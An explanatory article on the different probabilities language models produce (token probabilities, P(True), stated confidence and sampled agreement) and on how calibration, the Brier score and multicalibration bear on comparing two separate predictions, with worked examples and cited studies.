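# Interpreting and comparing the probabilities that language models give in separate predictions

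## What kinds of probability does a language model give?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next piece is to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. They compute probabilities at every step, and can also state one when asked. So there are several ways to get a probability that an answer is right or that an event will happen. Developers use these probabilities to decide which answers a person should check, while other people want a forecast.

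At least four different quantities are called "the model's probability", and which one a person gets depends on how they obtain it. Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain in Lisbon on Saturday and gets 0.72. In a separate query, which carries nothing over from the first, the same person asks whether the home side will win Saturday's match and gets 0.64. To tell whether the model rates rain as more likely than a home win, we first need to know how the person got the two numbers.

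### Tokens, scores and temperature

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give a short account of the computation. Each token of the input becomes a list of numbers. A stack of processing layers adjusts every list in the light of the others, and a last layer turns the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the model's vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

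pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / [exp(x₁/T) + exp(x₂/T) + … + exp(xₙ/T)]

Here xₖ is the logit of token k, n is the size of the vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the tokens in the same order, and the division makes the results add up to 1. With three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0, and T = 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The user usually chooses the temperature. A low value gives the most likely tokens a larger share, and a high value makes the shares more even. The same three logits yield 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, but 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2. Suppose that at T = 1 the token probabilities of "Yes" after the two questions are 0.72 and 0.64, and that "No" takes all the rest. The model then gives "Yes" 0.62 and 0.57 at T = 2, and 0.87 and 0.76 at T = 0.5. The order stays the same, but the gap changes from 8 points to about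 4 at T = 2 and 11 at T = 0.5, without any change in what the model has learned.

The meaning of a token probability depends on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its probabilities approximate how text of that kind continues. After a question about whether it will rain, "Yes" may be probable because rain is likely, or because people who write that question tend to get that reply. Post-trained models have been trained further, with rewards for qualities such as helpfulness or truthfulness. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that this training moves the probabilities away from those of the original text and towards outputs that earn reward.

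To write a whole answer, the system picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of the whole string is the product of the token probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each make a string with a probability of about 0.000014. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, which keeps very small results from being rounded to zero. In this example, the natural logarithms add up to about −11.16.

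### Four numbers for the same answer

Keeling and Street use the question "Who directed Fight Club?", whose correct answer is David Fincher. The table shows four ways to assign a probability to that answer. The figures in the last column are invented, but a single model could produce all of them.

| Number | How to get it | What it is literally a probability of | "David Fincher" |
|---|---|---|---|
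| String probability | Multiply the token probabilities of the answer | The model writing exactly these words next | 0.49 |
| P(True) | Show the model the answer, ask whether it is true, and read the token probability of "True" | "True" coming next after that prompt | 0.88 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a probability | The answer being right, according to the text the model wrote | 0.95 |
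| Sampled agreement | Ask the question many times and count the matching answers | The next answer saying the same thing | 0.94 |

The string probability is low here because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose the model gives "David" a probability of 0.50 and then "Fincher" 0.98, and the answer is almost certain to end there. The product is 0.49. Much of the remaining probability goes to "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher", which give the same answer. Length lowers the string probability further, since each extra token multiplies the product by another number below 1. A common fix is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) lists among its four confidence measures. For these two tokens, it is the square root of 0.49, or 0.70. The geometric mean is easier to compare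 across answers of different lengths, but it is no longer the probability of any event.

P(True) avoids the problem of wording by making the answer part of the question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability of each option. Researchers often divide the probability of "True" by the sum for "True" and "False" to exclude other continuations. The model usually has no explicit way to tell whether the proposed answer is its own, as Kadavath and colleagues note, so the same procedure can score answers from any source. It also suits forecasts, since one can ask whether the statement "It will rain in Lisbon on Saturday" is true.

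Stated confidence can be read directly from a model's reply, so it is the usual choice when a company does not reveal token probabilities. The prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA set of factual questions, asks for a best guess together with a percentage. The reply "95%" is sampled from token probabilities like any other reply, and the model may have given "95" a probability of 0.6 and "90" a probability of 0.3. The probability the model writes is therefore different from the probability that it writes it. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 had answered 897 to the sum 952 − 55. It distinguishes a written confidence of 61% from the log-probability of the answer and from the log-probability of the token "True".

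Measuring sampled agreement requires deciding which answers count as the same. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a second model to reduce "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" to one short answer. They define the probability that the count estimates as the sum, at temperature 1, of the string probabilities of all the strings with that meaning. In the Fincher example, the probabilities are 0.49 for the bare name, 0.20 for "It was David Fincher", 0.15 for "Fincher" and 0.10 for longer sentences. They add up to 0.94, so a hundred repetitions should yield about 94 matching answers. Agreement also depends on the sampling settings, since many systems draw only from the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total share (top-p sampling). Keeling and Street observe that a share close to zero almost guarantees identical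 answers, whatever the model has learned.

### Scoring the numbers against what turns out true

None of the four numbers alone shows how often answers given that number are correct, so researchers compare the numbers with outcomes over many questions. A small invented example is enough to illustrate the main measures. A model gives 50 answers a probability of 0.9, and 40 of them are correct. It gives another 50 a probability of 0.6, and 30 are correct.

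Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right. The first group is overconfident, because the model gives its answers 90% but only 80% are right. The second is calibrated, because the model gives its answers 60% and 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps over groups, or bins, of answers with similar confidence. The two groups here are the same size, so the ECE is half of 0.10 plus half of 0, or 0.05. The result depends partly on the choice of bins.

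Discrimination is how well the numbers separate correct answers from wrong ones, with correct answers getting higher numbers. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC for this record is 0.62.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. A forecast of 0.72 for rain scores 0.08 if it rains and 0.52 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score. The record above scores 0.205, while always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. A model that gave all 100 answers a probability of 0.70 would have an ECE of zero here, an AUROC of 0.5, and a Brier score of 0.21,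 slightly worse than the overconfident record.

Log-odds are another way to express a probability, not a measure of its accuracy. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.64 becomes 0.58 and 0.72 becomes 0.94. This scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, so the step from 1% to 2% is 0.70, about the same as the step from 33% to 50%.

We can use these measures to see how far apart the four numbers are in practice. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same 99 trivia questions. Each model gave an answer with a stated confidence, judged that answer in a second call, and then answered the question three more times. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities. Their P(True) is a number the model wrote in the second call, so strictly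 speaking it is another stated confidence.

| Model | Number | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated in a second call | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement of three samples | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.048 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated in a second call | 0.075 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
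| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement of three samples | 0.144 | 0.790 | 0.148 |

DeepSeek's second number averaged 0.78 although 91% of its answers were right, so asking again made the same model look far less sure of the same answers. Agreement was a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones. All three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, since a model that has learned a mistake will repeat it. With so few errors, the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance, but agreement had low figures for both models.

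These results don't always hold, though. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that agreement was the best of three signals in small Qwen2.5 models, using ten samples per question instead of three. On 842 questions, agreement had a worse ECE than stated confidence (0.070 against 0.037) but a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). After calibration, stated confidence clustered near the average success rate, much like the model above that answers 0.70 every time. Before calibration, it had almost no correlation with agreement or with the third signal, which they read from the network's internal state.

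If the 0.72 for rain is a stated confidence and the 0.64 for the match is a share of sampled answers, we can't tell from these numbers which event the model treats as more likely.

### Does the model believe it?

Calling these numbers a model's "confidence" suggests that they all measure one thing, the model's degree of belief, which philosophers call credence. Keeling and Street defend three claims about this idea.

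Keeling and Street first claim that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. They argue for this by ruling out two other readings. The attributions cannot be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers speak of confidence in facts about the world and not only in which token comes next. The attributions also aren't just labels for a useful number. Much of this research aims at honest models, and the researchers worry that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real confidence that the number might not match.

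Keeling and Street's second claim is that the existence of such states is plausible but not proven. The best argument for it is that credences might explain what models can do, such as keeping track of a simulated space from text alone. Researchers can also train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true, and it does better than chance. But statistical patterns in language might explain the abilities equally well, and internal activity that correlates with truth need not be a belief, let alone one that comes in degrees.

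The third claim is that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to detect them. A single stated confidence is only one random sample from the answers the model could give. Agreement among sampled answers shifts with temperature and sampling method, and even if both are fixed at neutral values (T = 1, no tokens cut off), there is still no account of why the spread of answers should reveal a credence. Token probabilities apply to tokens rather than to the propositions that beliefs are about, so deriving a credence from them requires a rule. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives "Yes" 0.70, other forms of yes 0.08, "No" 0.06, "probably" 0.12, and unrelated tokens 0.04. If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.70. Adding the synonyms makes it 0.78. Dividing that by the total for yes and no makes it 0.93. Keeling and Street reject all three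 rules, the last because "probably" also expresses an attitude to the question and there is no obvious way to include it. They add that rewording the question would also change the figures.

At about the same time, Hofweber and colleagues defended the last rule that Keeling and Street reject. They define a model's credence in a statement as the probability of assent divided by the probability of assent plus dissent, after the fixed question "Is it the case that p?". They deliberately leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure" because these are comments on the model's own confidence, which should be checked against the credence rather than built into it. The definition is workable, and fixing the question settles the choice of wording by convention, but this does not show that the convention identifies anything the model uses elsewhere. Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that base models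 have beliefs at all, since they are trained to match text rather than to aim at truth, and say the method would fail for a model able to lie.

Part of the dispute can be tested. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which Keeling and Street cite, proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for calling an internal state a belief. Later studies bear on two of these criteria, including coherence. Freedman and Toni (2025) reported in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* that the models of that time gave probabilities that violated basic rules of probability.

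There is better evidence that models use their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 four-option questions, first without and then with the option of not answering. A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would skip in the second. In Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the internal activity. Adding the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence cases made the model skip fewer questions, and subtracting it made the model skip more. This is close to the causal role Keeling and Street asked for, though only in one model and on one type of question. The study also supports Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement, because token probabilities and stated confidence each captured only part of the internal signal.

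Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number per case could explain many kinds of response. They gave nine models 500 cases from each of three fields (kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments) and asked for 16 responses to each case: a probability, two ratings and 13 yes-or-no decisions. For the most capable models, a hidden number inferred from some responses ranked the others correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The stated probability alone achieved more than 90% of that improvement over chance. It did much worse in weak models. This is the best evidence so far that a strong model's stated probability is tied to how the model acts, and it weakens Keeling and Street's third claim for those models.

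It does not remove chance, however. In the two models where Smolin and Wilder checked this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to write first. They also grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still decline to describe the models as having beliefs.

A number can be useful for practical purposes whether or not a belief lies behind it, even though Keeling and Street reject this reading as an account of what researchers mean. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) states the minimum requirement, which is that the signal must carry information about which particular items are correct. A model that stands by 99% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, fails this requirement. For the rain and match forecasts, the useful evidence would be a record of the same model's earlier forecasts,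 made with the same kind of number, prompt and temperature, compared with what happened.

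## If a model is well calibrated, does a higher probability mean a likelier answer?

Suppose that record shows that the model is perfectly calibrated: 72% of the events to which it gave 0.72 happened, and 64% of those to which it gave 0.64. Rain in Lisbon, at 0.72, could still be less likely than a home win, at 0.64, because each percentage is an average over every kind of event given that number. Weather events given 0.72 may happen well under 72% of the time, and football results given 0.64 may happen well over 64% of the time.

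### What calibration guarantees

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give a formal definition. Take a collection of questions with a model's answers, and draw one question-and-answer pair, X, at random. Let f(X) be the probability that the model gives to the answer being right, and let Y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated on this collection if

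P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every number p that it uses. The left-hand side is the share of right answers among all the pairs with the number p. For forecasts, Y is 1 if the event happens.

Calibration is defined for a particular collection of questions, and a model can be calibrated on one collection but not another. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) used past questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket to fit a correction to the forecasts of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The correction reduced the ECE from 0.111 to 0.040 on later questions from the same platforms, but raised it from 0.097 to 0.141 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market.

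The formula holds only the number p fixed. A much stricter requirement would be that f(x) equals the probability of a right answer for each individual pair x. Detommaso and colleagues give two reasons for not requiring this. First, once the question and the answer are fixed, the answer may simply be right or wrong, so the probability can only be 0 or 1. Second, no method could learn such a function from data without seeing every possible pair.

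Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) found in *Beyond calibration* that researchers sometimes confuse the two requirements. Their example is a calibrated classifier for cancer risk. Among people to whom it gives a probability of 0.6, 60% have cancer. But half of these people could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and the other half to one in which only 20% do, so 0.6 would be wrong for all of them.

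### Two fields and one calibrated model

Differences of this kind can reverse a comparison. Suppose a model makes predictions in two fields, A and B, and gives each prediction a probability of either 0.6 or 0.7. Each of the four combinations of field and probability contains the same number of predictions. The table shows how often the predictions in each combination come true.

| | Items with 0.6 | Items with 0.7 |
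|---|---|---|
| Field A | 80% | 90% |
| Field B | 40% | 50% |
| Both fields together | 60% | 70% |

The bottom row matches the model's numbers exactly, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet an item from field B with a probability of 0.7 is less likely to come true than an item from field A with 0.6 (50% versus 80%).

Calibration does support a weaker conclusion. If someone draws one item from everything with 0.7 and another from everything with 0.6, without knowing their fields, the first is likelier, at 70% against 60%. The item with the higher number is also likelier when both come from the same field. But the comparison can fail when the items come from different fields and the person knows which, as anyone comparing rain with a football match does. An item with 0.7 from A is 50 points likelier than one with 0.6 from B, while an item with 0.7 from B is 30 points less likely than one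 with 0.6 from A. The ten-point gap between the model's numbers is the average of these two differences. If football were like field A and weather like field B, the home win at 0.64 would be likelier than the rain at 0.72.

Even answers given the same probability by a calibrated model can differ widely in how likely they are to be right. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model assigns 0.8 to four answers. Two are about one topic and are right with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and two are about another and are right with probabilities of 0.9 and 1. The average is 0.8, so the model is calibrated, but someone who asks only about the first topic gets right answers 65% of the time, and someone who asks only about the second gets them 95% of the time.

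Real models can be well calibrated for some groups of questions and badly calibrated for others. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. They scored each answer by how well it agreed with other sampled answers. The scores were close to the true success rates over all 5,000 people and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found a similar split by language, with LLaMA3 calibrated only in English.

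The calibration of newer models also varies between sets of questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence on two large multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.076 on MMLU-Pro and 0.222 on SuperGPQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on both, with 0.025 and 0.059. ECE doesn't show whether stated confidence was too high or too low, so these figures don't prove that the less likely answer would get the higher number in any particular comparison. But when the typical error is 8 points on one set and 22 on the other, an 8-point difference between an answer from each set is weak evidence of which is likelier to be correct.

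### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score registers some of what calibration misses. One can split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each probability the model gives and the share of items given that probability that come true. Despite the name, lower is better, and a calibrated model scores 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the base rate, which is the share of all items that come true. Higher is better, because it means the model's probabilities separate likely items from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the questions.

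In the two-field example, the base rate is 0.65 and reliability is 0. Items given a probability of 0.6 come true 60% of the time, and items given 0.7 come true 70% of the time. Both shares are 0.05 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.05², or 0.0025. Uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.225.

A forecaster who took account of the field could instead report the four true frequencies, which are 0.8 and 0.9 in field A and 0.4 and 0.5 in field B. At the other extreme, a forecaster could always state the base rate of 0.65, much as the earlier model gave all 100 answers 0.70.

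| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| The model, with 0.6 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| Reports the four true frequencies | 0 | 0.0425 | 0.2275 | 0.185 | 0.75 |

All three are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But the model has only about 6% of the resolution that the true frequencies would give, so it barely improves on the constant forecast.

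Detommaso and colleagues use a shorter form, in which the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average variance of outcomes among items given the same probability. The variance term equals uncertainty minus resolution. They warn that a model with a lower Brier score than another may still be less well calibrated, because its better resolution may outweigh its worse calibration.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the score in a third way, into a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss. The grouping loss isolates the problem with the two fields, because it is the loss from giving the same number to items whose true probabilities differ. If all the items within each cell of the two-field table are equally likely, each cell's true probability is 0.2 away from the average for its number, so the grouping loss is 0.2², or 0.04. The calibration loss is 0, and the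 irreducible loss is the 0.185 that would remain even if the forecaster gave the true frequencies.

In practice nobody knows each item's true probability, so one can only find a lower bound for the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide items with similar scores into regions and compare how often each region's items come true. If items scored 0.7 come true 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, items with the same score are not equally likely to be true. The method misses any differences within a region, so a small estimate is only weak evidence that the grouping loss is small. For birth dates given by Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues estimated a grouping loss only about a sixth as large as the calibration loss, even though the scores were unreliable for whole nationalities.

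Real systems can come close to the forecaster who always states the base rate. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) applied a standard correction to an older question-answering system. On one set of questions the ECE fell sharply, but the corrected probabilities all lay between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together. Si and colleagues proposed replacing the ECE with a measure that averages the error separately over right answers and over wrong ones, and takes the mean of the two. Any forecaster who always states the same number scores exactly 0.5 on this measure. The correction hardly changed the system's score on this measure.

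Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in a newer model. They sorted the stated confidence of Gemini 3.5 Flash on MMLU-Pro into bins and replaced each number with the success rate of its bin. The ECE fell from 0.076 to 0.004, close to perfect, but the AUROC fell from 0.809 to 0.575, close to guessing. The same procedure lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC only slightly, from 0.851 to 0.836. Other corrections change the numbers but keep their order. In the study by Dai and colleagues, one of these cut the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.034. The AUROC stayed at 0.723, which means the forecasts were no better at showing which of two events was likelier.

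### Calibration within groups

The natural remedy is to ask for calibration in each field separately. Detommaso and colleagues take this idea, called multicalibration, from research on fairness in algorithms. A model is multicalibrated for a list of groups if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X is in G) = p

for every number p and every group G on the list. The groups may overlap, so that one question can count both as mathematics and as high-school level. To show why this matters, they compare questions about the capitals of US states with requests for citations to theorems in functional analysis. A model could be too modest about the capitals and too confident about the citations, and still be perfectly calibrated on the two together.

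A weaker requirement is that the average probability in each group matches the share of items that come true. The two-field model doesn't meet even this requirement, because its probabilities average 0.65 in both fields, but 85% of the items in A and 45% of those in B come true. Adding 0.2 to every probability in A and subtracting 0.2 from every probability in B corrects the averages, and in this example it also corrects all four cells. Correcting the averages doesn't always correct the individual probabilities. If the items given 0.6 in A came true 90% of the time and those given 0.7 came true 80% of the time, the same shift would correct A's average but leave its items in the wrong order.

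Suppose a model gives the number p to an item in field A and a higher number, q, to an item in field B. Let r_A(p) be the share of items with the number p in field A that come true, and r_B(q) the share of items with the number q in field B that come true. If we know only the fields and the numbers, the item from B is likelier exactly when r_B(q) is greater than r_A(p). Calibration within both fields guarantees this, because then r_A(p) = p and r_B(q) = q. Calibration over both fields together doesn't guarantee it, because it fixes only the average of r_A and r_B at each number, weighted by how many items each field has at that number.

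Calibration within each field isn't strictly necessary, however. It is enough that a given probability corresponds to the same frequency in both fields, and that higher probabilities always correspond to higher frequencies. Suppose that in both weather and football, events a model gives 0.9 happen 75% of the time and events it gives 0.8 happen 65% of the time. The model is overconfident, but an event it gives 0.9 is still likelier than one it gives 0.8, even if they are in different fields. A badly calibrated model can therefore support a comparison that a model with perfect overall calibration does not.

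To compare the two forecasts, one would need to know how often it rained when the model gave 0.72 to a weather question, and how often the event happened when it gave 0.64 to a football question. This would still compare only two kinds of forecast. The rate for rain in Lisbon in December may differ from the rate for weather questions in general, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for individual cases are impossible in general. Multicalibration covers only the groups on its list. A model that is calibrated on weather and on questions about Portugal can still be miscalibrated on weather in Portugal, unless that is a group of its own.

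The limit on calibration error is looser for small groups than for large ones. Detommaso and colleagues allow each group a squared calibration error of up to α, a tolerance that the user sets, divided by the group's share of all the items. If α is 0.01, a group with half of the items may have a squared error of 0.02, which is a typical gap of about 14 percentage points between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. For a group with 1% of the items, the limit is 1, which allows any error.

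Smaller groups also leave less data for each estimate. Manggala and colleagues, who group questions and answers by the similarity of their text, suggest at least 50 items for each range of scores. When the true frequency is one half, an estimate from 50 items has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, almost as large as the gap between 0.72 and 0.64.

Detommaso and colleagues tested multicalibration on P(True) scores from four models that are now old and small. They measured the squared calibration error for each topic in MMLU, a set of exam questions, and averaged it over the models. Before correction, the error was 0.024 in history and 0.178 in ethics, which correspond to typical gaps of about 15 and 42 percentage points between score and accuracy. Their best multicalibration method reduced the error in ethics to 0.019. In medicine it reduced the error from 0.062 to 0.006, while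 an ordinary binning method that ignored the groups reduced it only to 0.055. But another method that ignored the groups, fitting a smooth curve with two parameters, did almost as well as multicalibration, reducing the error to 0.021 in ethics and 0.007 in medicine. Much of the error was probably common to all topics, and correcting that kind of error doesn't require a list of groups.

### Two answers to the same question

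A single question can also form a group, if the model answers it many times and the user wants to know which answer is right. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. They wanted to improve a common method in which a model writes several lines of reasoning for the same question and the most frequent final answer is chosen. They weighted each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it, which helps only if right answers tend to get more confidence than wrong answers to the same question.

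Their thought experiment shows that calibration doesn't ensure this. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It gives every answer to an easy question a probability of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and with equally many easy and hard questions the AUROC is also 0.95. But they can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question, because both answers get the same probability.

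Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore define within-question discrimination. They pair every right response to a question with every wrong response to the same question, then calculate the share of pairs, across all questions, in which the right response has the higher confidence. Questions whose responses are more evenly split between right and wrong count for more because they produce more pairs. With 30 responses, a question with 15 right and 15 wrong produces 225 pairs, and one with 29 right and 1 wrong produces 29.

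The experiment used nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, three each from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Each model gave 30 responses to every question in four datasets: school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), and assorted reasoning puzzles (Big-Bench-Hard). Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four measures of confidence: a 0 or 1 written by the model, a number from 0 to 100 written by the model, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and P(True), which here is the token probability of "1" when the model had to write 0 or 1. The table shows averages over all models and datasets. The last column shows how many fewer responses weighted voting needed to match ordinary voting, when weighted voting used 10 responses per question.

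| Confidence method | ECE | Brier score | Within-question discrimination | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% |
| States 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% |
| States 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% |

The method with the best ECE was the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question, and it saved the fewest responses. P(True) was the best at both. With P(True), 10 weighted responses were as good as 18.6 ordinary ones. Ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by responses saved, but ranking them by ECE or Brier score did not.

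The ECE of 0.005 is less impressive than it looks because Taubenfeld and colleagues calculated the ECE and the Brier score after a correction that fits the numbers to the outcomes. After this correction, a method that writes only 0 or 1 still has only two possible values, and if the model nearly always writes 1, the method comes close to always giving the base rate. Such a method also produces many ties, and the published formula gives no credit for them, so its 52.2% may not be strictly comparable with the other figures. The table doesn't show that good calibration harms discrimination, since P(True) had the second-best ECE.

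On the harder mathematics questions, one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, gave the higher P(True) to the right response more often when the gap between the two values was larger.

These models date from 2024. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five newer open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One of their scores was the gap between the logits of the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the whole response. The test measures how well this score ranks responses, not calibration, because the score isn't a probability. A right response scored higher than a wrong one 80.1% of the time when the two came from different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they came from the same question. The AUROC over all pairs was 0.799, close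 to the first figure, because 99% of the pairs came from different questions. An ordinary AUROC therefore barely measures how well a score separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

Part of this difference comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. They are easy to rank against other questions, but they provide no pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question. Zhou and colleagues measured how well the average score for each question ranked the questions by the model's success rate. This figure fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only questions with both right and wrong responses. The corresponding average within questions, with each question counted equally, was 0.615, and the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 could have been chance.

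The score from the first thousand or so tokens of a response ranked the questions about as well as the score from the full response. But short openings were nearly useless for choosing between responses to the same question, and tokens near the end were more informative for that purpose. This suggests that the score early in a response mostly reflects how hard the question is for the model.

Stated confidence might likewise measure only the difficulty of the question. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four newer models on nine benchmarks. They rated each question's difficulty for one model by how many of the other three had solved it, and compared only questions with the same rating. The average AUROC of stated confidence fell only slightly, from 0.765 to 0.736, so stated confidence reflects more than the difficulty that all the models share. The rating has only four levels, though, and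 some differences in difficulty surely remain within each. Both this study and that of Zhou and colleagues also compared responses only within the same benchmark, so neither shows how well a model's numbers rank questions from different fields against each other.

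## Are language models calibrated, and what does training do to it?

A model's calibration depends on its stage of training and on how its confidence is measured. When base models answer directly, the rate at which their sampled answers agree is often well calibrated. Training that rewards only correct answers tends to make models overconfident, most clearly on questions unlike those they were trained on. Rewarding calibrated confidence corrects much of this overconfidence, but works less well on unfamiliar questions.

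### Early results

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three older models, T5, BART and GPT-2, in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* They found that the probabilities the models gave to answers did not match how often the answers were right.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues got much better results from base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They listed the possible answers to each question under letters and read the token probability of each letter, so that different wordings of one answer could not split its probability. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of exams and puzzles. Calibration usually improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It got much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", because the models chose that option too rarely.

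The same study briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns 0.98 into 0.83 and 0.90 into 0.71. The training had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not correct.

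OpenAI described a similar decline in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report. Nakkiran and colleagues cite that report as evidence that base models have calibrated token probabilities, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that reinforcement learning worsens calibration. GPT-4's probabilities were still far more reliable than GPT-3.5's. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers given a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% of the time for GPT-3.5.

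### Why text prediction can produce calibrated answers

Most of these results concern single answer letters. Sampled agreement on open questions depends on what the answers mean, but base models are trained without reference to meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why sampled agreement can still be calibrated. They treat the total probability of the most likely meaning as the model's confidence.

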